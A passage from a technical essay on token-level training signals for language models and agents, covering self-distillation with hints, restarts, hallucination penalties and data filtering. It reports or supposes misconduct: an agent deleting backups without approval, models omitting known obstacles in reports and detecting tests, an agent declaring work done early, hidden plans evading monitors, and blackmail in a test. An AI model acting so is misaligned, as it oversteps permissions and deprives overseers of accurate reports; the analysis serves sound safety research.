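The method in Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, is closer to Cursor's. After a failed run, the current model receives the task and the complete run and lists at most three turns that contributed to the failure. For each one, it also writes an explanation of what went wrong and what the agent should have done. This explanation is the hint for that turn, and the loss covers only the selected turns:

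loss = Σ KL(p without hint ‖ p with hint), summed over the tokens of the selected turns

Stopping at the end of the turn matters because the rest of the run follows from the original mistake. The hinted model would probably have acted differently, so its predictions for those later tokens are a poor target.

Yeo and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on BFCL v3, where a model calls functions over several rounds of conversation, and AppWorld, where it completes tasks in simulated apps. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four tries.

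| Method | Where it trains | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.9 | 6.0 |
| GRPO | Whole run, one score | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| SDPO | Whole failed run, with a hint | 30.8 | 9.7 |
| OpenClaw-RL | Every turn, each with its own hint | 28.3 | 7.7 |
| HINT-SD | First relevant turn | 36.3 | 16.5 |
| HINT-SD | Up to three relevant turns | 41.9 | 18.5 |

HINT-SD also took less than half as long per training step as OpenClaw-RL, since it skips most turns.

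The table lacks a comparison with hints at randomly chosen turns, which matters because training on fewer tokens can help by itself. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters towards a larger one and got 30.2% accuracy using every token, but 38.4% using a random 80% of them. Some of HINT-SD's advantage over SDPO could also come from training on fewer tokens.

Yeo and colleagues tested the location separately, without any training. They gave the agent the same feedback either at the start of a new run or just before the selected turn of the failed one. Success on BFCL v3 rose by 2.7 points with feedback at the start and by 8.7 points with feedback before the selected turn. But that turn may not have caused the failure, because late feedback can also help an agent recover from an earlier mistake.

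About 37% of the selected turns were among the first three, 45% were turns 4 to 8 and the rest came later. To check the selections, Yeo and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini choose the relevant turns independently. HINT-SD picked the same turn 85% of the time for errors in executing a tool call. For errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation, the two matched only 57% of the time, though they were within one turn of each other 85% of the time. If GPT-5.4-mini's choices were right, HINT-SD was less reliable on the mistakes that often produce no error message.

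### An error message is a poor hint

The content of the hint also affects which tokens change. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that needs to identify a user. Instead of asking for the user's name, it invents one and looks it up, and the tool returns "user not found". When this message was the hint, the predictions of the hinted and unhinted models differed mostly on the invented name. Training on that difference could just teach the agent to invent a different name.

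Liu and colleagues then had the model read the completed run and write a short diagnosis of each turn, which they used as the hint. Over all turns in which the agent had used the wrong tool, the share of the disagreement that fell on the tool's name rose from 2.2% to 37.6%, while the share on the arguments, such as the invented name, fell from 39.8% to 9.1%. More than half of the disagreement remained on the reasoning before the call.

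More information in the hint doesn't always help. When the hint was a complete successful run of the same task, training reduced Qwen3-4B's success rate on customer-service tasks from 27.2% to 22.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the hinted model favouring the successful run's next action, even when the agent's own situation called for a different one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* found that using correct answers as hints also makes repeated attempts more alike and extra attempts less helpful.

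Training with diagnoses raised success to 34.9%, slightly above GRPO's 33.2%, with one run per task instead of eight. This is encouraging because when one of the researchers checked 75 of the diagnoses, only 59% were correct, while 9% were partly correct and 32% were wrong or empty. One recurring error was to blame the latest turn instead of the earlier one where the run went wrong. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the suggested corrections directly, success was only 29.1%, probably because the model was then trained to imitate the wrong suggestions too.

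### How often the signal misses the mistake

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, a 2026 analysis of self-distillation on programming tasks, looked at the token where the hinted and unhinted models disagreed most. In 45 to 71% of cases, that token had nothing to do with the program's logic. Many of these tokens were in comments or docstrings, the short descriptions programmers attach to functions. The token with the most disagreement was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases.

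Changing that token could still help. When the hinted model replaced only that token and the unhinted model wrote the rest, 9.9% of the programs were correct. When the hinted model also wrote the rest, 13.3% were. Some of these programs may have succeeded only because the model had another try. But a different comment can also change the code that follows, much as one comma changed the solution to the birthday problem. SDPO may therefore improve a model without finding its mistakes. That is enough to raise a benchmark score, but a problem for a developer who wants to remove one fault and leave everything else alone.

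Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured the signal against actual outcomes. They sampled many continuations after each likely next token and recorded how often each token led to a correct answer. Both reinforcement learning and distillation change a token's raw score according to the same formula:

change for token j = p(j) × (f(j) − average f)

For reinforcement learning, f(j) is the chance of success after token j. For distillation, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Armandpour and colleagues scored how closely the two sets of changes agreed at each position, from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). On reading-comprehension questions, the average was about 0.03, with a standard deviation between 0.83 and 0.91. The distillation signal must therefore have pointed away from success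 at a large share of positions. Some disagreements were only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

The size of the disagreement hardly separated useful signals from harmful ones, with correlations below 0.05. The signal was somewhat better on wrong answers than on correct ones (0.044 against 0.011 for the smaller model), which supports HINT-SD's choice to train only on failed runs. However, the models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and their teachers either had worked solutions in context or were larger models. A hint about one specific mistake may well give a cleaner signal.

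*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result on long runs. The researchers tried two kinds of self-distillation on an agent that had to fix code that wouldn't compile, with hints about how to reason towards the correct repair. The agent fixed about 36% and 35% of the test cases, compared with 48% for their GRPO baseline. In one version, it learned to declare the job finished too early, after about 12 steps instead of 21. In the other, it became worse at editing files and at stopping at the right time.

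Li and colleagues think the signal was diluted by the many tokens that hardly affect the result, such as file paths and log text. Their method probably made this worse, because they summed the divergence over all the agent's tokens and subtracted the total from the run's reward, which turned a token-level signal into a single score. An attempt to apply the signal token by token, with a much larger weight, soon became unstable. The experiment is therefore good evidence against distilling entire long runs, but it doesn't test training on one selected turn. Scores for individual steps did raise accuracy, from 48% to 53%.

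Keeping an outcome reward alongside the hints, as Cursor did, offers some protection. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) warns that without an outcome reward, self-distillation can reinforce locally plausible tokens in runs that are wrong overall.

### Restarting from an earlier point

A more direct way to find the decision is to go back to different points in the run, let the model continue several times from each, and compare the results. If most continuations from before a step succeed and most from after it fail, that step caused the failure. *Cliff Tokens* used this idea to find where the success rate drops sharply in mathematical solutions.

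Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, train a model by restarting its failed solutions just before the first mistake. The model samples solutions until one fails, then identifies the first wrong step. The program keeps everything before that step and samples four new continuations. It compares these four with each other, as GRPO does, but does not train on the beginning they share. It also samples four solutions from scratch, so the total of eight is no higher than in the GRPO runs used for comparison.

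If only one step in ten leaves room for improvement, the method's theoretical guarantee needs 100 times fewer samples when it chooses where to restart than when it restarts at random, provided that something can reliably recognise those steps. In practice, the method had the best results on 7 of 10 benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, while random restarts did about as well as GRPO.

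By Claude Opus 4.5's judgment, about half of the restart points in programming solutions came after the first error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the kept text was free of errors, but in only 16.3% when it already contained the error. Restarting too late has the same problem as marking only the span where the mistake shows, because the step that caused the failure is in text that training does not target.

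*R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies restarts to agents. The model diagnoses a run, picks the turn where the problem first appeared and tries again from there with its own advice in the context. Training removes the advice and pairs the old beginning with the new ending. On simulated household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.93, compared with 0.72 for GRPO. The method excludes the shared beginning from the update, but most of the gain didn't depend on this, since the score was still 0.91 with the beginning included.

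R³L's restarts are also weaker evidence about causes. The second attempt has advice the first lacked, so its success shows that the agent could still recover from that turn. It doesn't show that the original mistake was made there. A causal test should use the same instructions for the continuations before and after a step.

Such a test takes many continuations. With four, an estimated success rate of 50% has a standard error of 25 percentage points, and reducing that to about 6 takes 64. Testing every turn of a 100-turn run would therefore take 6,400 continuations, equivalent to about 3,200 complete runs. A developer can avoid most of this by testing the middle of the run first, then continuing to test the middle of whichever part contains the change from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. That takes about seven tests, or 450 continuations, although it may miss other turns that also mattered.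 Armandpour and colleagues, who wanted estimates for individual tokens, needed 45,000 to 200,000 continuations per question.

Restarts also need a result that a program can check and an environment that it can restore. A program can restore deleted files from a copy, but it can't unsend an email, so tests on agents mostly have to run in simulation.

### An agent that exceeds its permissions

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix its failing nightly backups. The agent may read anything on the server, but it needs approval to delete files. In turn 8, it discovers that the disk is full and writes, "The quickest fix is to delete the old snapshots." It spends the next 21 turns listing snapshots, checking their dates and finding an account that can delete them. In turn 30, it deletes them without asking.

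HINT-SD might never examine this run, because the backups now work and the task counts as a success. The developer needs a separate check, such as a log of deletions made without approval. The log shows the command in turn 30, which is the visible span. That command also passes the test for a local failure, since the agent could have asked for approval at that point.

Restarting the agent from different turns in a copy of the system can show where it made the decision. Suppose 12 of 64 continuations (19%) from before turn 8 end in an unapproved deletion, compared with 51 (80%) from just after it and 60 (94%) from just before turn 30. The deciding token is then probably in turn 8. The developer can next replace only the sentence about deleting snapshots with a plan to ask for approval, and restart again. If unapproved deletions remain common, the sentence described the plan without causing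 it, and training on that sentence alone would mainly change what the agent writes down.

If the rate falls, turn 8 should be the main target, and training should cover both its reasoning and its tool call. The hint should come from the company's rules, because a model that treated the deletion as acceptable can't be relied on to diagnose the mistake. Yeo and colleagues also warn that feedback from the model may reinforce harmful behaviour.

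Turn 30 needs training too, because an agent can arrive at an unapproved deletion in many ways and the rule applies to all of them. But self-distillation with a hint is risky here because it computes probabilities for the tokens the agent originally wrote, and turn 30 may begin with "Now I'll delete the snapshots." If the hint then makes a request for approval more likely in the tool call, training teaches the model to announce a deletion and do something else. The action is better, but it no longer follows from the reasoning, so the reasoning is less useful for monitoring the agent. If training covers only the reasoning, the agent might stop stating its plan but still carry it out, as happened with the model that Baker and colleagues trained.

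A safer approach is to have the hinted model rewrite turn 30 from the beginning. It might write, "I was going to delete these snapshots, but that needs approval," and then send the request. The developer removes the hint and trains on the complete new turn, as R³L does with its retries. Someone should check that the new turn doesn't refer to the hint or to later events, since Liu and colleagues found that diagnoses sometimes relied on information the agent couldn't have had yet.

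None of these experiments trained an agent to respect permissions. The closest case is the customer-service agent that invented a name, but there the researchers measured completed tasks. A test of permissions would have to count unapproved deletions in new runs, including runs where the agent forms its plan early. It should also include tasks where the agent already has approval, because a model that has only learned to stop might refuse to delete anything.

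## Which kinds of untruthfulness can be marked in the text?

An invented name, date or figure usually takes up only a few tokens, and a grader can find it by checking the response one claim at a time. Two methods from 2026 use such checks to train models. Neither helps much with a response that misleads even though every claim in it is true.

### Wrong figures in otherwise sound answers

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer financial questions from supplied documents. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated, and the median was 1.87%. But when the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the questions had at least one response with a hallucination. Questions with hallucinations in at least five of the eight responses accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations.

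A single negative score for such a response would mostly penalise correct tokens, as with the leaked phone number.

BALTO, short for balanced token-level policy optimization, uses a language model judge to split each response into factual claims and check them against the document. In each false claim, the judge then marks the smallest wrong part. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for example, it marks only "11.4%". If N⁻ is the number of wrong tokens in the response and N⁺ the number of tokens in supported claims, each token's advantage is:

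- −1 if the token is wrong
- N⁻ / N⁺ if it belongs to a supported claim
- 0 otherwise

Suppose a response has 4 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1 and each supported token gets 4/40, or +0.1, so the total is 0. The correct part of a false claim gets 0, as do words that make no factual claim. If a response has no errors, all its advantages are 0, so the model gains nothing by adding safe claims to an answer that is already correct.

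Li and colleagues tested the balance by changing the advantage on supported tokens. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. On these questions, 34.6% of the untrained model's responses were free of hallucinations. A response counts as informative if it keeps enough of the information in the untrained model's response.

| Advantage on supported tokens | Total in the example | Free of hallucinations | Informative |
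|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| N⁻ / N⁺ | 0 | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| 0.3 | +8 | 40.6% | 62.4% |
| 1 | +36 | 49.6% | 77.4% |

With no positive advantage, training only penalizes the model, which can avoid penalties by leaving things out. With a fixed positive advantage, a response with four errors still has a positive total, which grows with every safe claim the model adds. The balanced version reduces both problems, but more than 40% of its responses were still too uninformative.

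Balancing the advantages does not balance their effects on the model. If the wrong tokens have an average probability of 0.5 and the supported ones 0.9, the total pushes on their raw scores are −2.0 and +0.4, respectively. This may be why doubling the positive advantage did less harm than halving it.

BALTO produced the largest share of hallucination-free responses in all six tests, which covered two Qwen3 models and three datasets. It beat the strongest other training method by 3.1 points on average and by 6.7 at most. Its average lead was 2.7 points on a combined score, which multiplies the hallucination-free share by the share of informative responses. These gains are modest. On the financial questions, GRPO with a reward for the proportion of correct claims had already raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination-free share to 91.7%, so most of the improvement came from checking claims, which both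 methods do. BALTO's main advantage there was that more of its responses were informative (57.9% against 51.1%).

BALTO training hurt the smaller model more. After training, only 42.1% of Qwen3-4B's answers to the financial questions were informative, and its combined score was 37.3, compared with 57.1 for the untrained model. The comparison favours the untrained model, whose responses count as fully informative by definition, and some of the lost information was presumably false. The rest was true information that the trained model left out, and BALTO cannot penalise omissions.

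The results depend heavily on the quality of the marks. When Li and colleagues penalised whole false claims instead of the smallest wrong part, the hallucination-free share for Qwen3-8B fell from 92.5% to 82.4%. They also deliberately added errors to the labels. Missing 20% of the wrong tokens lowered the share to 87.5%, and marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong lowered it to 76.5%. One would expect the second error to do more damage, because in the example it adds 8 supported tokens to the 4 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the penalised tokens are correct. The judge does make this kind of mistake. When people checked 90 samples, they found that 81.3% of the claims it had judged false were false.

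Under simplifying assumptions, including that every response has the same number of wrong tokens (N⁻), Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's if the response has more than 4 × (N⁻)² tokens. A response with 4 wrong tokens must therefore be longer than 64 tokens, and one with 10 must be longer than 400. The proof covers only part of the noise, but in one experiment BALTO's updates were about a tenth the size of the other methods'.

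BALTO checks whether an answer agrees with a document, not whether it is true. One of the three datasets, ConFiQA, deliberately supplies documents that contradict known facts, so a faithful answer repeats the document's false claims. BALTO also cannot check answers to general questions that users ask without supplying a document.

### Taking back an invented fact

RLFR, short for reinforcement learning from feature rewards, doesn't need a document. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, introduced it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes that read the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B, much as Obeso and colleagues did to detect invented entities. The method has four steps:

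1. One probe locates passages that make a checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates whether the claim is false.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the model looks at the passage again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short intervention.
4. A probe scores the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning uses that score.

A retraction has to identify the specific error, and a correction also has to supply a true replacement. The researchers trained a separate probe for each, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so an unreadable correction would score low overall even if the probe wrongly rated it highly. As a further protection, they ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training. Scoring 300 training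 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade every intervention.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

- 10 disappeared because the trained model invented less
- 35 disappeared because interventions in the text made the model more careful in the rest of the response
- 13 disappeared because interventions resolved them
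- 42 remained

Most of the gain therefore came from correction at run time, which requires keeping the probes running after training. When the researchers left the interventions out of the trained model's context, the reduction was 31%. The untrained model reached about the same figure when the probes monitored it and its interventions were added to its context. Showing a model its corrected mistakes as it writes thus appears to work about as well as the training did without that feedback. The full system also wrote 32 interventions for each suspect claim and used the best one.

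RLFR trains the model to respond well when the probes flag a claim, and does not penalise the tokens of the false claim itself. The 10-point improvement in the model's ordinary writing is a side effect. The effects of training were only slightly concentrated on unsupported tokens, where the average KL divergence from the original model was 10 to 20% larger than on supported ones. This divergence varied considerably between training runs.

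The model did not learn to avoid making claims, which is a risk when training against a hallucination detector. This may be because the reward applied to interventions and not to the original response. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per response, compared with 63.6 before training, although the number fell to 59.1 when interventions appeared in the text. Scores on most standard benchmarks stayed within a point of their original values, but one general-knowledge score fell by 2 points.

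The probes found only 56% of the hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. It therefore dealt properly with about a third of the errors it still made (0.56 × 0.58 = 0.32). Prasad and colleagues hope to apply the same approach to sycophancy, but a probe has to be applied to a passage, and sycophancy often isn't contained in any single passage.

### What a response leaves out

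Omissions are a current problem in the most capable agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a failure it calls "Blocker Deception". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The tests may understate the problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. OpenAI never released an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*).

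Suppose an agent has to combine four quarterly sales files, and the third is missing. It reports: "I combined the sales files into one table. The totals match the source files. The table is in the reports folder." Every claim is true, but the report doesn't mention the missing file. BALTO would find no wrong tokens and set every advantage to zero, and a grader that rewards the proportion of correct claims would give the report full marks. That grader might give a lower score to a more honest report that mentioned the missing file but got its name wrong.

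No single token caused the omission, either. If a longer report has ten places where a sentence about the missing file could begin, each with a 5% chance, the probability that the report never mentions the file is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Each place contributes equally to the omission, and a disclosure at any of them would prevent it.

### Grading the place where the disclosure belonged

A developer could still choose one of those places, perhaps the one after the first sentence, and train the model there. Penalising the token the model wrote there would be a poor way to do this. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.80, "It" 0.15 and "However" 0.05, and only "However" leads to the missing file. Removing "The" and keeping the ratio of the other two gives "It" 0.75 and "However" 0.25. The model would still leave out the file three times out of four, and it would have learned to avoid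 a harmless word.

Supplying the missing sentence is much better, such as "The file for the third quarter was missing, so the table doesn't include it." Training can then cover only the tokens of this sentence. If its probability at the chosen place rises from 5% to 90%, the overall chance of an omission falls from 60% to about 6%, even if its probability at the other nine places doesn't change. Self-distillation with a hint could do the same without a prepared sentence. The model would get a hint that the file was missing and that the user needs to know, and training would cover only the final report.

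An omission can have a local correction even though it has no faulty span. To identify the omission, the grader needs information beyond the response about what it should have contained. For example, the grader could compare an agent's report with a log of failed steps. The training data should also include runs in which every file was present, because otherwise the model could learn to report missing files even when none are missing.

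The evidence for this is indirect. Cursor used hints about communication but published no comparison without them. Response-level grading is also less of a handicap here than for a wrong figure. Suppose three of eight reports mention the missing file and score 1, while the other five score 0. GRPO gives the three an advantage of about +1.3 and the rest about −0.8. The disclosing sentence occurs only in the reports with a positive advantage, so no negative advantage offsets the increase in its probability. If none of the eight mentions the file, all the advantages are zero, and a supplied sentence or a hint becomes the more useful signal.

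Misleading selection is harder to correct because there may be no single missing sentence. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories still shifted beliefs by about 39% as much when they had to be accurate as when the model was free to lie. Removing the few remaining false claims would probably leave most of that effect. A grader needs to assess the impression the response leaves. For the used car, it could ask one model that has read only the dealer's response whether the car is in good condition, ask another that has read the inspection report, and compare the answers to produce a score for the whole response.

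### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is easiest to mark when it produces a false statement. In tests that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A reader who knows the correct answer can mark the false admission. But "You're right, I made a mistake" is the right response when the user has found a real error, so the training data would have to include both cases, or the model might learn never to admit a mistake.

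A slightly too generous review of a user's novel has no single sentence that can be marked as untruthful. To detect the bias, a researcher could submit the same chapters many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's. If the ratings average 8 for the user's work and 7 for the stranger's, the model is flattering users, although either rating could be reasonable by itself. Comparing token probabilities with and without the user's claim to be the author, as *MEMCALIB* does with stored notes, could show which words the claim made more likely. The difference might consist of small changes in the probabilities of dozens of words, such as "vivid" where the model would otherwise have written "clear".

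The pressure to agree with users comes partly from the training reward. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that training on human feedback favours whatever people reward, and that raters prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and marking the worst compliments in the text would not have changed that reward.

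### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the statements it makes with 90% confidence are true. One wrong statement can't show that a model is badly calibrated, since one in ten should be wrong at that level. If only 700 of 1,000 such statements are true, the model is overconfident, but the error isn't in any single "90%".

Token-level training can still help if the model states its confidence as a number. The developer knows which token to train, even though nobody can tell from a single answer that the number was wrong. A standard way to score the number is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If 70% of the statements are true, stating 90% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, while stating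 70% gives 0.21. Training to lower the score over many answers would therefore move the stated number towards the real accuracy.

Models usually express confidence less directly, by giving an exact date or leaving out "probably". People tend to like confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that reward models learn this preference from human annotators, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

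### Does scoring teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A grader could mark each date, but correcting them would not stop the model from inventing a birthday for someone else. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to two general causes, one in pretraining and one in how developers score models.

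The argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. The model classifies a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. Then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

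The factor of 2 is easiest to see for errors that the model classifies as valid. The model generates each one with probability above 1/|E|, but each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. When the model misclassifies valid statements, it assigns them too little probability, and most of the missing probability has to go to errors. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own writing and real text fall above the threshold. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

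One person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V| / |E|, is about 0.005. With a misclassification rate of 15% and a δ of 0.02, the model must be wrong at least 27.5% of the time. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining is expected to be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model is expected to invent at least about 20% of them, even if the training data contain no errors.

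Later training can avoid this limit. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its answers no longer resemble its training data, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

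The same incentive appears in the GRPO formula. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times, with two right guesses, four wrong ones and two admissions that it doesn't know. The table gives the advantages under two ways of scoring.

| Scoring | Right guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only right answers count | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.19 |
| Wrong answers also cost 1 point | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

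Training with accuracy scoring makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to be honest. The penalty reverses this because the guesses were right only a third of the time. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

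In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
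|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it would lower every model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty they tried.

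The models still guessed too much when the penalty was stated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. This is good evidence of overconfidence. It could be because training has taught the models to guess, or because they can't tell which of their answers are wrong.

The experiment is weaker evidence about why models guess, because it changed the questions and the scoring but trained no models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They influence which models and methods developers choose, and developers can choose differently. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it is slightly less accurate than o4-mini on the same questions; it abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Human raters who prefer confident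 answers would also keep rewarding guesses even if the scoring changed on every benchmark. Accuracy scoring is probably one cause among several, but it is unusually easy to change.

The argument also limits what marking wrong facts can achieve. When the answer is in a supplied document, correcting one figure can teach a model to read figures more carefully, which helps with the next document. A corrected birthday contains no information about anyone else's birthday, but the habit of retracting or abstaining can carry over, so for facts of this kind "I don't know" may be a more useful replacement than the right date. However, if the next round of reinforcement learning scores only accuracy, each abstention will get the same negative advantage as a wrong answer.

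## Which failures are spread so widely that no span can be marked?

A developer who can't mark a fault in a model's responses could instead find and delete the training examples that caused it. This works when the fault comes from a distinct group of examples, but it makes surprisingly little difference for many of an assistant's ordinary habits.

### Deleting the examples that seem responsible

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried this with OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training data. They took the version that had finished mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data. They then chose seven behaviours that set the fine-tuned model apart:

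- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to 100 questions for each behaviour.

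To find the examples responsible, Rosser and Lee scored all 25,000 with several methods. A language model judge read each one. A probe trained on responses that clearly showed or lacked the behaviour scored the activations. Another method looked for examples where fine-tuning had shifted the activations in the same direction as it did on questions that bring out the behaviour. EK-FAC used gradients to estimate how much each example had influenced the model's answers. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, fine-tuned again from the same starting point, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned after the same number of examples had been removed at random.

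Except for refusal, the targeted deletions generally did no better than random ones. Deleting the top 2,500 examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 50 examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings". The probe appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model also scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour, so the fine-tuning had probably failed.

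Bold type is easy to locate in a response because a program can find every instance. But when Rosser and Lee deleted all the bold markers from the fine-tuning data, the share of responses with bold type didn't fall. A penalty on bold markers in the model's own responses might still work, since it doesn't depend on where the habit came from.

As one would hope, deleting the top examples reduced refusal. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone never produced refusals, but they came back when the researchers added the top 25% of refusal examples.

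### A control in which filtering worked

The methods may have failed because they were bad at finding the right examples. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice makes a model give harmful answers about other subjects too. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
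|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge found almost all the bad examples. The probe missed nearly a quarter of them, but filtering with the probe still removed most of the misalignment, so a filter doesn't have to catch every bad example.

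This was an easier test than the main experiment, however, because all the bad examples were of one recognisable kind and each method could delete half the data. If half of the 25,000 ordinary examples each taught a habit slightly, deleting a quarter of the data would still leave many examples that teach it.

### Why the other habits survived

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these habits through tiny contributions from nearly every example. Or the model may have already learned them in earlier training as part of a persona (a set of traits that go together), and almost any assistant-like example brings out the whole persona.

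Rosser and Lee lean towards the persona explanation. Fine-tuning only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, produced every behaviour except refusal, although bold type and validating feelings were less common. OLMo's mid-training also included 100 billion tokens rich in instructions and reasoning. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on every behaviour and matched it on some. Filtering worked somewhat better when they began from the version before mid-training, as one would expect if the model had already learned these behaviours during mid-training.

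The setup was a small-scale imitation of real fine-tuning that used 1% of the data and trained only a small set of added weights. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers passed a basic test of whether they were usable, compared with 98% for the published OLMo. Models that did worse on that test often showed less of the behaviours, so some of the measured differences may reflect how well a model acts as an assistant.

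Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found something similar in a much stronger model, and a remedy. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When trained on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both problems largely disappeared when it was trained on the responses OLMo had trained on, which came from other models.

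The researchers then removed the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date from the Gemini-written data, which had almost no effect on the confusion about dates. Keeping the prompts but swapping in the other models' responses eliminated the confusion. The same thing happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play. When an example is removed, the model seems to generalise from similar examples that remain, whereas a replacement teaches it something different. Loss masking has the same weakness at the level of tokens, since it removes the training signal from the masked tokens without supplying a different one.

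### Narrow training with broad effects

The broad misbehaviour in Rosser and Lee's control is called emergent misalignment. The best-known case is the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code. Emergent misalignment is nearly the reverse of the bold type, because its cause is a recognisable set of training examples but the resulting faults can appear in answers about anything.

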